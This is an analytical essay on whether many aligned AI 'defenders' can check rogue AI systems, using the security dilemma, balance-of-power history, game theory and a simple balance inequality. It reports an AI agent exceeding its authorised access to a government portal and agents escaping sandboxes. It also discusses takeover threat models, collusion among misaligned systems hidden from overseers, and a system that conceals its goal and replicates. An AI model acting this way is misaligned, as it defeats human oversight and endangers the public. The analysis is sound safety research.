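# Does the security dilemma undermine the hope that many AI systems will check rogue ones?

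## The hope, the worry and the ideas behind them

Capable AI systems may one day act against the wishes of the people who run them. One common answer, balance-of-power optimism, is that many such systems will exist, most will behave well, and the majority will stop any that do not. The main strategic objection to this view is based on the security dilemma. Scholars of international politics have described for more than seventy years how a state that arms for its own safety can frighten its neighbours into arming too. Likewise, an AI system strong enough to find and stop a dangerous one could also do great harm to other people, and those who do not own it may want one of their own.

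Suppose a harmful AI system has copied itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries, including state B. State A authorizes its own powerful AI system to enter foreign networks, find the copies and disable them. B's officials see software controlled by A moving through machines in their country, able to shut down whatever it finds. A's government says the copies are its only target. That may be true, but A may also be using the hunt to map B's networks, or it may be honest now and use the same access in a crisis three years later. Before it can know which, B has to let the operation run, demand that A stop, or build a system that can do the same. If B builds one, A's officials will soon face the same uncertainty about B's intentions.

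Something similar has already happened, with criminals in place of the harmful AI. According to Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, a memorandum President Trump issued on 12 August 2026 lets vetted private companies, under federal authority, collect intelligence from adversary networks and disrupt or destroy systems and the data in them. Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks* reported that the targets are foreign cybercrime organisations, though Baldoni's *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) presented the new rules as a step towards containing AI-powered threats. Sixteen days after the memorandum, China revised its National Defence Mobilisation Law for the first time since 2010, which Fair Observer calls "a similar move". The dates do not show that China was responding to the United States, and a government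 would normally need more than sixteen days to prepare such a law. But an outside observer quickly treated the two moves as similar, and officials on either side could do the same.

### Rogue systems, defenders and owners

A rogue system is an AI system that pursues harmful ends outside its owner's control, or a harmful one that its owner releases on purpose. The definition includes deliberate release because the victims face the same problem either way and may be unable to tell whether the system escaped or was released as an attack.

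The incidents of 2026 fit the definition only loosely. In June an OpenAI agent working on a research task went beyond its authorised access and entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, where it reached non-public files. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until September, and that investigators found no compromise of patients' confidential data. The agent had escaped its owner's control, but the article describes no harmful aim beyond getting its task done. Some specialists dislike the word "rogue" for such cases. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable called the label "a dangerous way of deflecting blame" in TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. He has a point if people take the word as an excuse, but it describes what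 a system does, and the company that built and ran the system is still responsible for it.

A defender is an AI system that follows its owner's intentions and whose owner has given it the power to find, block or disable rogue systems. Defenders can differ greatly in reach. The British government plans to use advanced AI against AI threats, and TechRadar reports that two pilot programmes have already helped to find and patch more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems. A defender of this kind repairs its owner's machines, while the one in the opening case breaks into other people's machines.

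The owner is the state or company that controls a defender and decides what to use it for. Discussions of AI safety often treat the owner and the system as one, which is a serious mistake here. Researchers call a system aligned when it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. B can know that A's defender is aligned in this sense, and will therefore obey A, without knowing what A will order. So B may be quite sure that the defender would never turn on its owner and still fear it, for the same reason that a government fears a disciplined foreign army more than a mutinous one.

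A's good intentions do not remove the worry, because intentions change. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that a government content with the status quo may give way to one that is not. He counts this among the reasons states hesitate to cooperate even when all of them would gain. A perfectly aligned defender passes to the next government with the rest of the arsenal and serves it just as faithfully. B would have less to fear from a defender built to refuse an aggressive order even from its owner, provided that B could confirm that it would refuse.

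### The balance of power

The balance of power is an old idea about how states stay independent without a ruler over them. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others combine against it, as the European powers eventually did against Napoleon. They can do this without liking one another, as long as each would rather live among several powers than under one.

Optimists about AI apply the same reasoning to AI systems. They compare a rogue system to Napoleon and the many aligned systems to the coalition against him. The comparison is somewhat persuasive because a system that tried to seize power would threaten nearly everybody, giving them a reason to resist it.

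It also leaves out the defenders' owners. The states that fought Napoleon decided for themselves whom to fight, whereas each defender acts for an owner, and the owners have quarrels of their own. A coalition of defenders therefore needs some cooperation among owners, if only an agreement not to interfere with one another while their systems pursue the rogue. The reasoning that makes owners combine against a rogue system can also turn them against whichever owner has the strongest defender. If owner A's system can enter any network and disable what it finds there, owners B and C may decide that A is the power that threatens to dominate, and balance against A.

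### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one party takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. These steps can be ordinary. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) lists building armaments, putting forces on alert and forming alliances.

People recognised the security dilemma long before it had a name. In the fifth century BCE, Thucydides traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no higher authority over them must worry about attack, so they gather power. Their power makes other groups less secure and compels them to prepare for the worst. Since nobody in such a world ever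 feels entirely safe, the accumulation of power has no natural end.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar conclusion in 1951 by different reasoning. According to Booth and Wheeler (2008) in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Herz attributed the problem to the structure of a world of separate groups, while Butterfield attributed it to how people think. In Butterfield's view, people know that they mean no harm and cannot fully grasp how their defensive preparations look to someone who does not know this. Butterfield called this the "irreducible dilemma".

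Jervis, whose 1978 essay remains the standard statement of the security dilemma, argued that the dilemma varies in strength. If it were the whole story, he asked, why "are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that some states can survive misjudging their neighbours. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions plain. Austria had strong powers on every side and would already be in grave danger by then. The dilemma was therefore acute for Austria and mild for Britain, although both lived in the same lawless system. If AI attacks turn out to be fast and ruinous, most owners of AI systems will be closer to Austria's position. Jervis also tied the strength of the dilemma to whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones and whether attack or defence has the advantage.

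The best-known example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Jervis points out that any such fleet would inevitably threaten every state with a coast to raid, trade to cut off or colonies to isolate, whatever the British wanted. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, Britain protested that the German navy could only be an offensive weapon. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, but that a British victory at sea would not bring Britain "any nearer to Berlin".

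Jervis calls the British view "half correct". Germany did build its navy for use against Britain, so the two sides were not both innocent. But the British overlooked that the Royal Navy could hold German colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel, which was obvious in Berlin. The dilemma is clearest on the British side, because a fleet honestly meant for protection was also a means of coercion. The loyalty of its crews, the naval counterpart of alignment, did not reassure Germany.

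That mixture of motives matters for the argument about AI. Booth and Wheeler split the dilemma into two decisions. A government must first interpret what a rival is doing, though it can never be fully certain, and then choose whether to show firmness or offer reassurance. Once it concludes that the rival is a definite threat, it faces a hostile power rather than a dilemma. An owner bent on domination will arm whether or not anyone else builds defenders, so the defenders shouldn't be blamed for the race that follows. The security dilemma adds a separate objection to balance-of-power optimism only where owners who would rather have held back arm out of fear.

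American missile defence is a closer parallel to the opening case than the dreadnoughts are. The George W. Bush administration justified its planned interceptors as protection against a limited attack by "rogue states", chiefly Iran and North Korea. Russian and Chinese planners considered the interceptors alongside America's offensive missiles. A country that destroys most of an enemy's missiles in a first strike needs to intercept only the few that survive, so interceptors can form part of an attack. According to Booth and Wheeler, strategists find the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons almost meaningless once they consider a whole arsenal together. The United States said its target was a third party, but this did little to reassure Moscow or Beijing. B would be in the same position if A said its defender was aimed only at the rogue system.

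### Anarchy, and who lives under it

In international relations, anarchy means that there is no higher authority to protect the parties and enforce agreements between them. The word does not imply chaos, since many states live under anarchy for decades without fighting.

The security dilemma depends on the absence of an authority over both sides. Jervis observes that in a town with police, a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Two AI companies under one government are in a similar position. If one company's defender broke into the other's data centre and deleted a working system, the victim could sue and prosecutors could bring charges. Each company can therefore rely on the law for much of its protection, and need not match every capability the other acquires. If A's defender did the same to B, there would be no court whose judgment A had to accept,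 so B has to protect itself.

Anarchy also tempts states to act beyond their borders. Jervis cites the Austrian statesman Metternich, who argued in the case of Italy's small states that every state is sovereign at home, but that the great powers have a duty to supervise because a false step at home may disturb the neighbours. A government could use almost the same argument to justify sending its defender into foreign networks, since a rogue system on B's servers is a danger to A. The areas that states try to protect also tend to grow. Arthur Balfour complained that at every discussion of the gateways of India he found a new sphere to guard, further from India than the last.

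Fear of the other side can even lead states to overlook mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum recommended building a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, though that would have spared both the expense.

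The line between companies and states is less clear in practice. Governments can have authority over companies without using it. TechRadar reports that the companies whose agents broke out of test environments in 2026 have so far faced scrutiny but no punishment. Authority can also collapse inside a country, and Booth and Wheeler count the ethnic groups of the Balkan wars among those who have faced the dilemma. Even friendly governments have no authority above them. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American laboratories had tested them. Britain had no one to appeal to and had to negotiate with the White House for access. When a company acts abroad under its government's authority, as the August memorandum allows, it becomes part of the relations between states, even if it is subject to courts at home.

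### What the objection has to prove

The optimistic claim is that in a world with many capable AI systems, most of them aligned, the aligned ones will keep any rogue system in check. An opponent who starts from the security dilemma has to establish a chain of four steps:

1. Stopping rogue systems takes defenders with considerable power, perhaps including the power to act on other people's machines.
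2. Owners of rival systems will see that power as a threat to themselves.
3. They will respond in kind, and the result will be a race.
4. The race will leave rogue systems unchecked.

Opponents tend to argue hard for the second and third steps and take the fourth for granted. But the dilemma can be real without making the optimistic claim false. Britain and Germany's naval race went on for years and left each with more warships. A race in defenders might likewise produce many capable systems whose owners distrust one another but which together still stop every rogue system that appears. Such a world could be expensive and dangerous, and could end in a war between owners, but the claim about rogue systems would still be true. The claim fails only if the race weakens the check on rogue systems, for instance because owners refuse to let one another's defenders in while a rogue system spreads.

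Whether the chain holds depends on three assumptions. The first is about whether B can tell a defender from an attacker by observing what it is able to do. The second is about whether B can verify A's claims about its defender instead of taking A's word for them. The third is about how many defenders work independently of one another, and how many rival owners there are with no common authority above them.

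## How many aligned systems are supposed to stop a rogue one

Balance-of-power optimists expect aligned AI systems to stop a rogue one because they would greatly outnumber it. If thousands of capable systems are running when one goes rogue, and nearly all the others do what their owners want, the rogue system faces their combined strength. It starts with a small share of the world's computing power and money and has to hide, while the defenders can work in the open, hire people and call the police. Developers will sometimes make mistakes in training, but a flaw in one system does limited harm while the others are sound and much stronger in total. On this view, the world can live with occasional rogue systems, much as it lives with crime, so long as most capability stays with systems that obey their owners and the owners use enough of it against rogue systems in time.

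### LeCun's police

The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist when TIME interviewed him in January 2024. The interviewer asked what would happen if attack proved easier than defence and open publication put strong models into the wrong hands. LeCun said he preferred to open the technology as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and the "bad guys" would always trail behind. "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI," he said. When asked about someone building the urge to dominate into an AI system, he repeated the phrase and added that smarter, good systems would take the bad one down, "the same way we have police or armies."

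The interviewer objected that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that the police have a legal monopoly on force in most of the United States, yet Americans can buy a gun anywhere and many own very powerful weapons. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. He granted that there are millions of ways to build bad AI, but thought the real question was whether there is a way for it to go right.

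LeCun is right that a police force can keep order without owning every gun, but it can do so because of the legal monopoly he mentioned in passing. An officer with a warrant may enter a house and arrest the owner, the owner may not do the same to the officer, and more officers come if the owner resists. A's defender would have no such authority in B.

LeCun had drawn the comparison more narrowly in 2019. In a public debate on Facebook, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio summed up LeCun's proposal as defensive military robots that would kill only rogue AIs. LeCun corrected him, saying the defenders would be like police, not the military, because they would have jurisdiction over AI systems and not people. By 2024 his comparison included armies. The narrower version is more reassuring, but a rogue system always runs on somebody's machines, so a defender with jurisdiction over AI alone would still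 shut down other people's computers.

LeCun, who now chairs AMI Labs, has not grown more worried. He told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 1 October). He blamed the year's rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their systems (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). Leaks may well explain how the agents got out, but as long as companies keep building leaky sandboxes, somebody has to stop the agents that escape.

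Yann LeCun's latest argument concerns the pace of AI progress more than the strength of the systems that would stop a rogue one. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no system will suddenly appear with superhuman powers and rule humanity. If he is right about gradual progress, the strongest system will usually be only a little ahead of the next, which greatly helps the defenders.

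### Buterin's second-strongest AI

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without making them better at attacking. He applied the idea to AI takeover in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, a system called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone.

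Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are. If the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. For airborne disease, he guesses that better air might cut transmission fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and a mild boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He calls the whole argument speculative, but his numbers do show how several modest defences can combine into a strong one.

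He also lowers the standard defenders have to meet. An AI that already holds a powerful position has much to lose, so a high probability of even partial failure may be enough to deter it from attacking.

Buterin admits that he is more hopeful about computer security than most specialists. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find many bugs, but once everyone has one, developers can run it before they release their code and can prove mathematically that the most critical parts do what they should. He expects defenders to win in the long run, at least for the systems that keep people alive.

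All this depends on three conditions that he states openly. Consensus-1 must not control the local authorities that run physical security, be able to hack every country's defences at once, or dominate the world's information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. All three conditions require independence from the strongest AI, because the second-strongest is useful only if the strongest has not captured it.

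LeCun wants good AI systems to take down bad ones, whereas Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He cites the security dilemma as one reason why hunting will not work in a world without a dominant power. Defences such as air filters in A's hospitals, by contrast, do not frighten anyone in B. He has kept to this position. In March, *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026) recorded his unease at enormous data centres full of copies of the same system. In May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

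Kokotajlo accepts the preference for armour but doubts that armour will be enough. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers because giving everyone body armour is not feasible. He thinks the same applies to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In his view, the world may survive some misaligned weaker systems, but the most powerful ones have to be aligned. If he is right, the optimist can't entirely avoid relying on systems that hunt rogue ones.

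### Whose side the other systems take

Both versions assume that the other AI systems would side with their owners, but they might side with one another instead. Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building AI as many specialised services rather than one general agent, argued in 2022 that such collusion is difficult. The systems would have to recognise one another as allies, agree on a plan and hide it from the people watching, and a single system that reported the plan could spoil it. Developers can make collusion harder still by training the systems differently, giving them separate tasks, limiting their communication and having some check the work of others. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, also suggest cutting or guarding the lines of communication between systems.

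Drexler's remedy requires at least one of the systems to be aligned. In the discussion that Kokotajlo opened, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would have the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Another commenter thought that one of them might do better by joining humanity against its rivals in return for, say, 80 per cent of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither enforce such a bargain nor check that it was genuine. He seems right if nobody can inspect the superintelligence. Optimists should therefore count only aligned systems as defenders and not rely on rogue systems fighting each other.

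Deterrence is another way for many independent powers to stay safe. An intruder has to avoid notice at every stage of an attack, because a single sign may be enough for a defender to detect it, and bigger attacks leave more signs. If detection leads reliably to punishment, even a selfish party does better by behaving. Let q be the probability that others catch and stop an attacker, G what the attacker gains by succeeding and L what it loses by failing. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L, so the attacker holds back when q is above G/(G + L). If the attacker would lose nine times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, a 10 per cent chance of failure is enough to deter it.

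Deterrence works better on owners than on rogue systems. A government that releases a harmful system on purpose has cities, trade and allies to lose. A rogue system that expects its developers to delete it anyway loses very little by trying. If L is only a ninth of G, the chance of failure has to exceed 90 per cent to deter it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom otto.barten and Martin quote, makes the same point about a model that knows its successor will arrive in months and so may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. Such early attempts would tend to be weak, so defenders could defeat them by force even if deterrence failed.

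### Detect, attribute, agree, act

Superior numbers aren't enough to beat a rogue system by force. Somebody also has to detect it, trace its actions back to it, agree with others on a response, and act before it spreads too far.

otto.barten and Martin work through an invented case. An AI system that manages logistics passes its safety tests but has a hidden flaw: it tries to maximise its own control of the network. It plants spare copies of itself under the guise of fault tolerance and exploits small weaknesses in the control systems of partner warehouses. Security monitors notice odd encrypted traffic. Separate tools, which track how AI systems use computing power, notice that this one is spending a great deal on copying itself. Advisory systems put the two alarms together and name the likely culprit. A crisis centre then coordinates several organisations, which isolate the servers, patch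 the holes and shut the system down.

The story illustrates well how layers of defence can make up for one another's weaknesses. But it is an easy case, because everyone in it belongs to the same network and wants the same outcome.

The rogue system in the opening case, which has copies in a dozen countries, is harder to stop at every step. Each government sees only the copies on its own soil, and these may behave well until enough of them are in place. Once a government finds one, it has to work out whether the system escaped or somebody sent it, because a neighbour's accident calls for a different response than an attack. Then B has to agree to let A's defender in, or to send its own and trust A to do its part. The defenders also have to reach nearly all the copies at about the same time, because any that survive can multiply again.

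Some defensive strength is lost at each of four steps, because some owners never notice the threat, others blame the wrong party, others refuse to join and others arrive too late. If each step removes a fifth of what remains, about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) is left to fight the rogue system.

### The balance condition

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. Set the capability of all AI systems in the world at 1. The rogue side has a share s of it, so everyone else has 1 − s. Only a fraction f of that remainder joins the fight. Attack may also be easier than defence, so let one unit of the rogue side's capability cancel m units of the defenders'. The defenders win if

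f(1 − s) > m × s.

Multiplying out the left side gives f − f × s > m × s. Adding f × s to both sides gives f > (m + f) × s, and so the others check the rogue side if

s < f/(m + f).

The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured m or f for a contest of this kind.

| Attacker's advantage (m) | Fraction committed (f) | Largest share the defenders can beat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
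| 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5% |

If attack and defence are equally easy and every defender takes part, the defenders beat any rogue side with less than half the world's capability. If attack is three times as effective as defence and only half the defenders take part, a rogue side with a seventh of the total can match them. The threshold depends only on the ratio of m, the attacker's advantage, to f, the fraction of defenders that take part, so owners who hold back half their defenders do as much damage as a discovery that doubles the attacker's advantage.

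LeCun put m below 1 in the 2019 debate. He said that a machine designed solely to neutralise a rogue one would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. If m were 0.5 and every defender took part, they could beat a rogue side holding up to two-thirds of all capability. But the claim about specialised machines comes from contests with fixed rules, such as chess. A rogue system can change how it attacks, and a defender specialised against its earlier attacks may then be useless.

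The inequality also helps with a disagreement about how large a lead is safe. Kokotajlo fears that aligned systems six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, but he would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the front. Suppose ten companies run one system each, nine of the systems are equally capable, one is ahead, and capability doubles every six months. A leader six months ahead is twice as capable as each rival and holds 2/11, or 18 per cent, of the total capability. A leader three months ahead holds 13.6 per cent. If m is 3 and f is 0.5, the limit is 14.3 per cent, so the defenders lose to a leader six months ahead and narrowly beat one three months ahead.

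The invented numbers favor Kokotajlo's intuition, and small changes would reverse the result. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems tolerable, because even a superior system would have to wait years for broad physical infrastructure to be built. Kokotajlo's stronger point is that companies may merge or drive one another out of business before the danger appears. Once one misaligned system has more than half of all capability, the defenders lose whenever m is at least 1, however determined they are. He also expects that aligning its AI would set a company back more than three months, so the safest system may not be among the leaders.

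His group, the AI Futures Project, now wants to prevent such concentration. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the non-profit behind *AI 2027* proposes to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. So pessimists who expect a single leader to win and optimists who expect many AI systems to check a rogue one can agree on keeping s small.

An optimist who relies on the balance condition has to assume a good deal:

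- Capabilities add up, so that ten systems with a tenth of the strength each are worth one strong one. This fails if the strongest system can think of a plan that none of the weaker ones would foresee.
- The defenders notice the rogue system while its share is still small. The share grows as the system copies itself and takes over machines, so a fight that is easy in the first week may be hopeless in the tenth.
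- Most other systems are aligned and do not fail for the same reason at the same time.
- Owners are willing to commit their defenders to the common fight, whatever they fear from one another.
- The defenders survive the opening blow. Superior numbers are worth little if the first attack disables them.
- No single kind of attack is so effective that success in it decides everything.

Several critics reject one or more of these assumptions without mentioning rivalry between owners.

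### Attack may simply be easier

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes concludes that in many scenarios good AGIs could not protect the world from bad ones. One reason is that the offence-defence balance favours attackers, and he doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would change that. The remedies he considers feasible are drastic: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct, or building a massive defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe.

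Thiessen, in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, illustrates the imbalance with an AI that guards a house. The AI can't just wait for attacks on the house, since an attacker may cut the power from far away or destroy the AI's processor with a laser. To be sure of protecting the house, it would have to watch and control much of the world, perhaps all of it. The example overstates the difficulty if taken literally, because people protect their homes tolerably well without ruling the world. But they do so by accepting some risk, and they can accept much more risk from burglars than from an AI takeover.

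The imbalance probably varies by type of attack. otto.barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favourable to attackers at present and cyber conflict as moderately so, while physical defence depends on the situation. They call these ratings speculative. Buterin's filters and bug-finders could help defenders in biology and computing if people install them in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, doubts that they will. Under Kokotajlo's post, he asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by AI. That is a fair challenge to anyone who expects defences to appear unprompted, but the British government's patching pilots suggest that funding can produce them.

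### One open door

Engineers often defend a system with several imperfect layers, hoping that one will catch what another misses. otto.barten and Martin point out that this fails if an attacker can win in a single domain and winning there is enough for a takeover, because strength in the other domains doesn't help. They call this the single domain theorem. In terms of the balance condition, the rogue side's share has to be below the limit in every domain that could decide the outcome, not just on average. If there were five such domains and the defenders had a 95 per cent chance of holding each, independently, they would hold all five only 77 per cent of the time.

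Much depends on which domains are enough by themselves. In the theorem's example, an AI escapes from training, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. Defenders could intervene at the escape, at the persuasion or at the weapon. A deadly engineered disease is more worrying because it leaves fewer chances to intervene after its release, which is why Buterin puts so much effort into air filters.

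### Weapons built out of sight

Seth Herd, who also writes about AI alignment, accepts in his comments on otto.barten and Martin that such defences could work as a stopgap for months to years. He argues that they may hold against AGI, but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. Such a system might move its first factories underground or into space, where rivals can't monitor them, and build more there until it had a weapon nobody had prepared for. It would not need allies, and the deterrence argument would also fail, because a system with hidden reserves could survive any retaliation.

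In that case the balance condition fails at the moment of detection, because the defenders would be comparing themselves with the share they could see, and the true share might be many times larger. Optimists can reply that secret factories need energy, materials and transport, which all leave traces, and that a rogue system is at its weakest while it is building them. How reassuring this is depends on how far ahead the system is. Barten replied to Herd that people disagree widely about how powerful AI will become, and that without a consensus it makes sense to prepare for both outcomes. Even a stopgap of a few years would help if governments used the time to keep anyone from building a superintelligence they could not control.

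### Defenders that nobody dares to use

The people in charge may also hesitate to let a good system fight. Byrnes lists lack of human trust among the reasons why good AGIs would fail. The hesitation is sensible, because a defender that can enter any network and disable what it finds would be a catastrophe if it turned out to be misaligned. Buterin also warns that a powerful AI could subvert a centralised defence and use it to attack. An owner can reduce this danger by giving the defender narrow tasks and asking a person to approve each important step, but every restriction makes the defender slower or weaker, which lowers f in the balance condition. Better alignment tests would ease the problem, since an owner with good evidence that its defender is sound could safely give it more freedom.

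Then there is the law. Rogue systems can steal money, break into data centres and blackmail officials, whereas an aligned defender answers to people who are liable for what it does. otto.barten and Martin conclude that LeCun's good AI may have no legal right to stop the bad one. They compare five forms that a defender could take:

| Form of defender | What it could do | Where it would have to stop |
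|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few legal options beyond its clients' servers |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers with wider powers | Only after a crime, and only on its own state's territory |
| Army | Act against foreign targets | Normally not against its own citizens, and with a risk of war abroad |
| Security service | Carry out secret operations at home or abroad | Discovery could cause escalation |
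| Sovereign | Exercise the powers of a state | The constitution, and perhaps the need for a democratic mandate |

A lawful defender has advantages too. It may have open access to money, staff, public communication and the help of the authorities, while a rogue system must steal or deceive to get them. Permission to act is easy to get if the owner of the machines wants help, but difficult if the owner believes the system is harmless or wants it to take over. A police defender could then step in only after the system had broken a law, which may be too late. A system that took power by persuasion alone might never break one.

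Parliaments could give defenders wider powers at home, although those powers might threaten citizens as well as rogue systems. They can't grant powers in other countries, so if a rogue system is in country B and B refuses to let country A's defender in, A has to wait for B to deal with it or risk a war by sending the defender anyway.

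## How empowering defenders can start an arms race

Suppose government A does not want to depend on B's permission in the next emergency, so it gives its defender more computing power, a stock of unpublished software flaws and practice in working inside foreign networks without their owners' help. A and B can end up in an arms race even if A has no plan to use any of this against B and B only wants A to leave it alone.

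B's officials think an attack is unlikely but cannot rule it out, and they cannot wait for certainty because a response would take many months to build. They strengthen B's defender until it can reach A's networks. A's officials never threatened B, but they now see it becoming able to shut down their power stations. They conclude that B was hostile all along and strengthen A's defender again, which B's officials take as proof that they were right to worry. Each side has now spent a great deal, faces a stronger system than the one that first alarmed it, and would have less time to think in a crisis.

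Jervis traces A's misreading to a failure of empathy much like the one Butterfield described. A's officials cannot see B's response as fear because they know that they mean no harm. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt targeted should remember the Bible's line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. A's government could likewise say that only someone who means to release a rogue system need fear its defender, and then treat B's objections as evidence that B means to release one.

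A numerical example shows how much this mistake matters. Suppose A's officials start out 80 per cent confident that B wants only safety, and assume that an ambitious B would certainly strengthen its defender. If the officials realise that a peaceful but frightened B would do the same nine times in ten, their confidence falls only to 78 per cent when they learn that B has done it. If they think a peaceful B would feel no alarm and would do it only one time in ten, their confidence falls to 29 per cent.

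### The assurance game

Jervis explains the problem with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at his post. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but one who doubts his companions will go for the rabbit. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each party will cooperate if it is sure enough that the others will.

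The two owners face a similar choice. Each can hold back by limiting its defender to patching flaws and removing intruders on the owner's own machines, or arm by giving the defender the power to act on other people's machines. The illustrative numbers below rank the outcomes for each owner, with A's payoff first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
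| **A arms** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both owners like mutual restraint best. But if B arms, A would rather arm too (1) than stay unarmed against B's defender (0). Mutual restraint and mutual arming are therefore both stable, because neither owner gains by changing course alone.

What A should do depends on p, the probability that B will hold back. If A holds back, it gets 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 3p. If A arms, it gets 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which averages 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is the better choice when

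3p > 1 + p, and so when p > 1/2.

The trust threshold p* is therefore 1/2. A needs to think that B is more likely than not to hold back.

That is an easy standard, because being the only unarmed owner was only slightly worse than a shared race. Now suppose an armed defender could win a conflict with its first blow, by disabling the other side's defender and the power grid that feeds it. Let the payoff for being caught unarmed fall from 0 to −4 and leave the rest alone. Holding back now averages 3p − 4(1 − p), which is 7p − 4, and it beats arming when

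7p − 4 > 1 + p, and so when p > 5/6.

In the second game, A holds back only if more than 83 per cent sure that B will too. Neither owner has become greedier, and both still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If A is 70 per cent sure of B's restraint, A holds back in the first game but arms in the second.

Jervis thinks this harm from misplaced trust drives the dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve tonight without food may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his friends. States can usually be more patient because they are hard to destroy. When a friend feared that war would ruin England, Adam Smith replied that there is "a great deal of ruin in a nation". In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that catastrophe was all but certain if the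 Russians got the bomb first.

For any payoffs of this kind, p* equals L/(L + G), where L is what an owner loses by holding back instead of arming when its rival arms, and G is what it gains by holding back instead of arming when its rival holds back. In the first game, L and G are both 1. In the second, L is 5 and G is still 1.

### Where trust would not help

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by arming, whatever the other does. The first game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for arming alone rises from 2 to 4. If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A should therefore arm even if it fully trusts B not to, although both owners would be better off if neither armed. Jervis notes that repeating the game can make cooperation possible, because an owner that expects to deal with its rival indefinitely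 has future benefits to lose, but repetition helps little if the first betrayal may end the contest.

The possibility of a decisive first strike makes being caught unarmed worse, but it also makes being the only armed owner more attractive. Being the only armed owner might then become worth more than mutual restraint, in which case the owners would no longer be in an assurance game.

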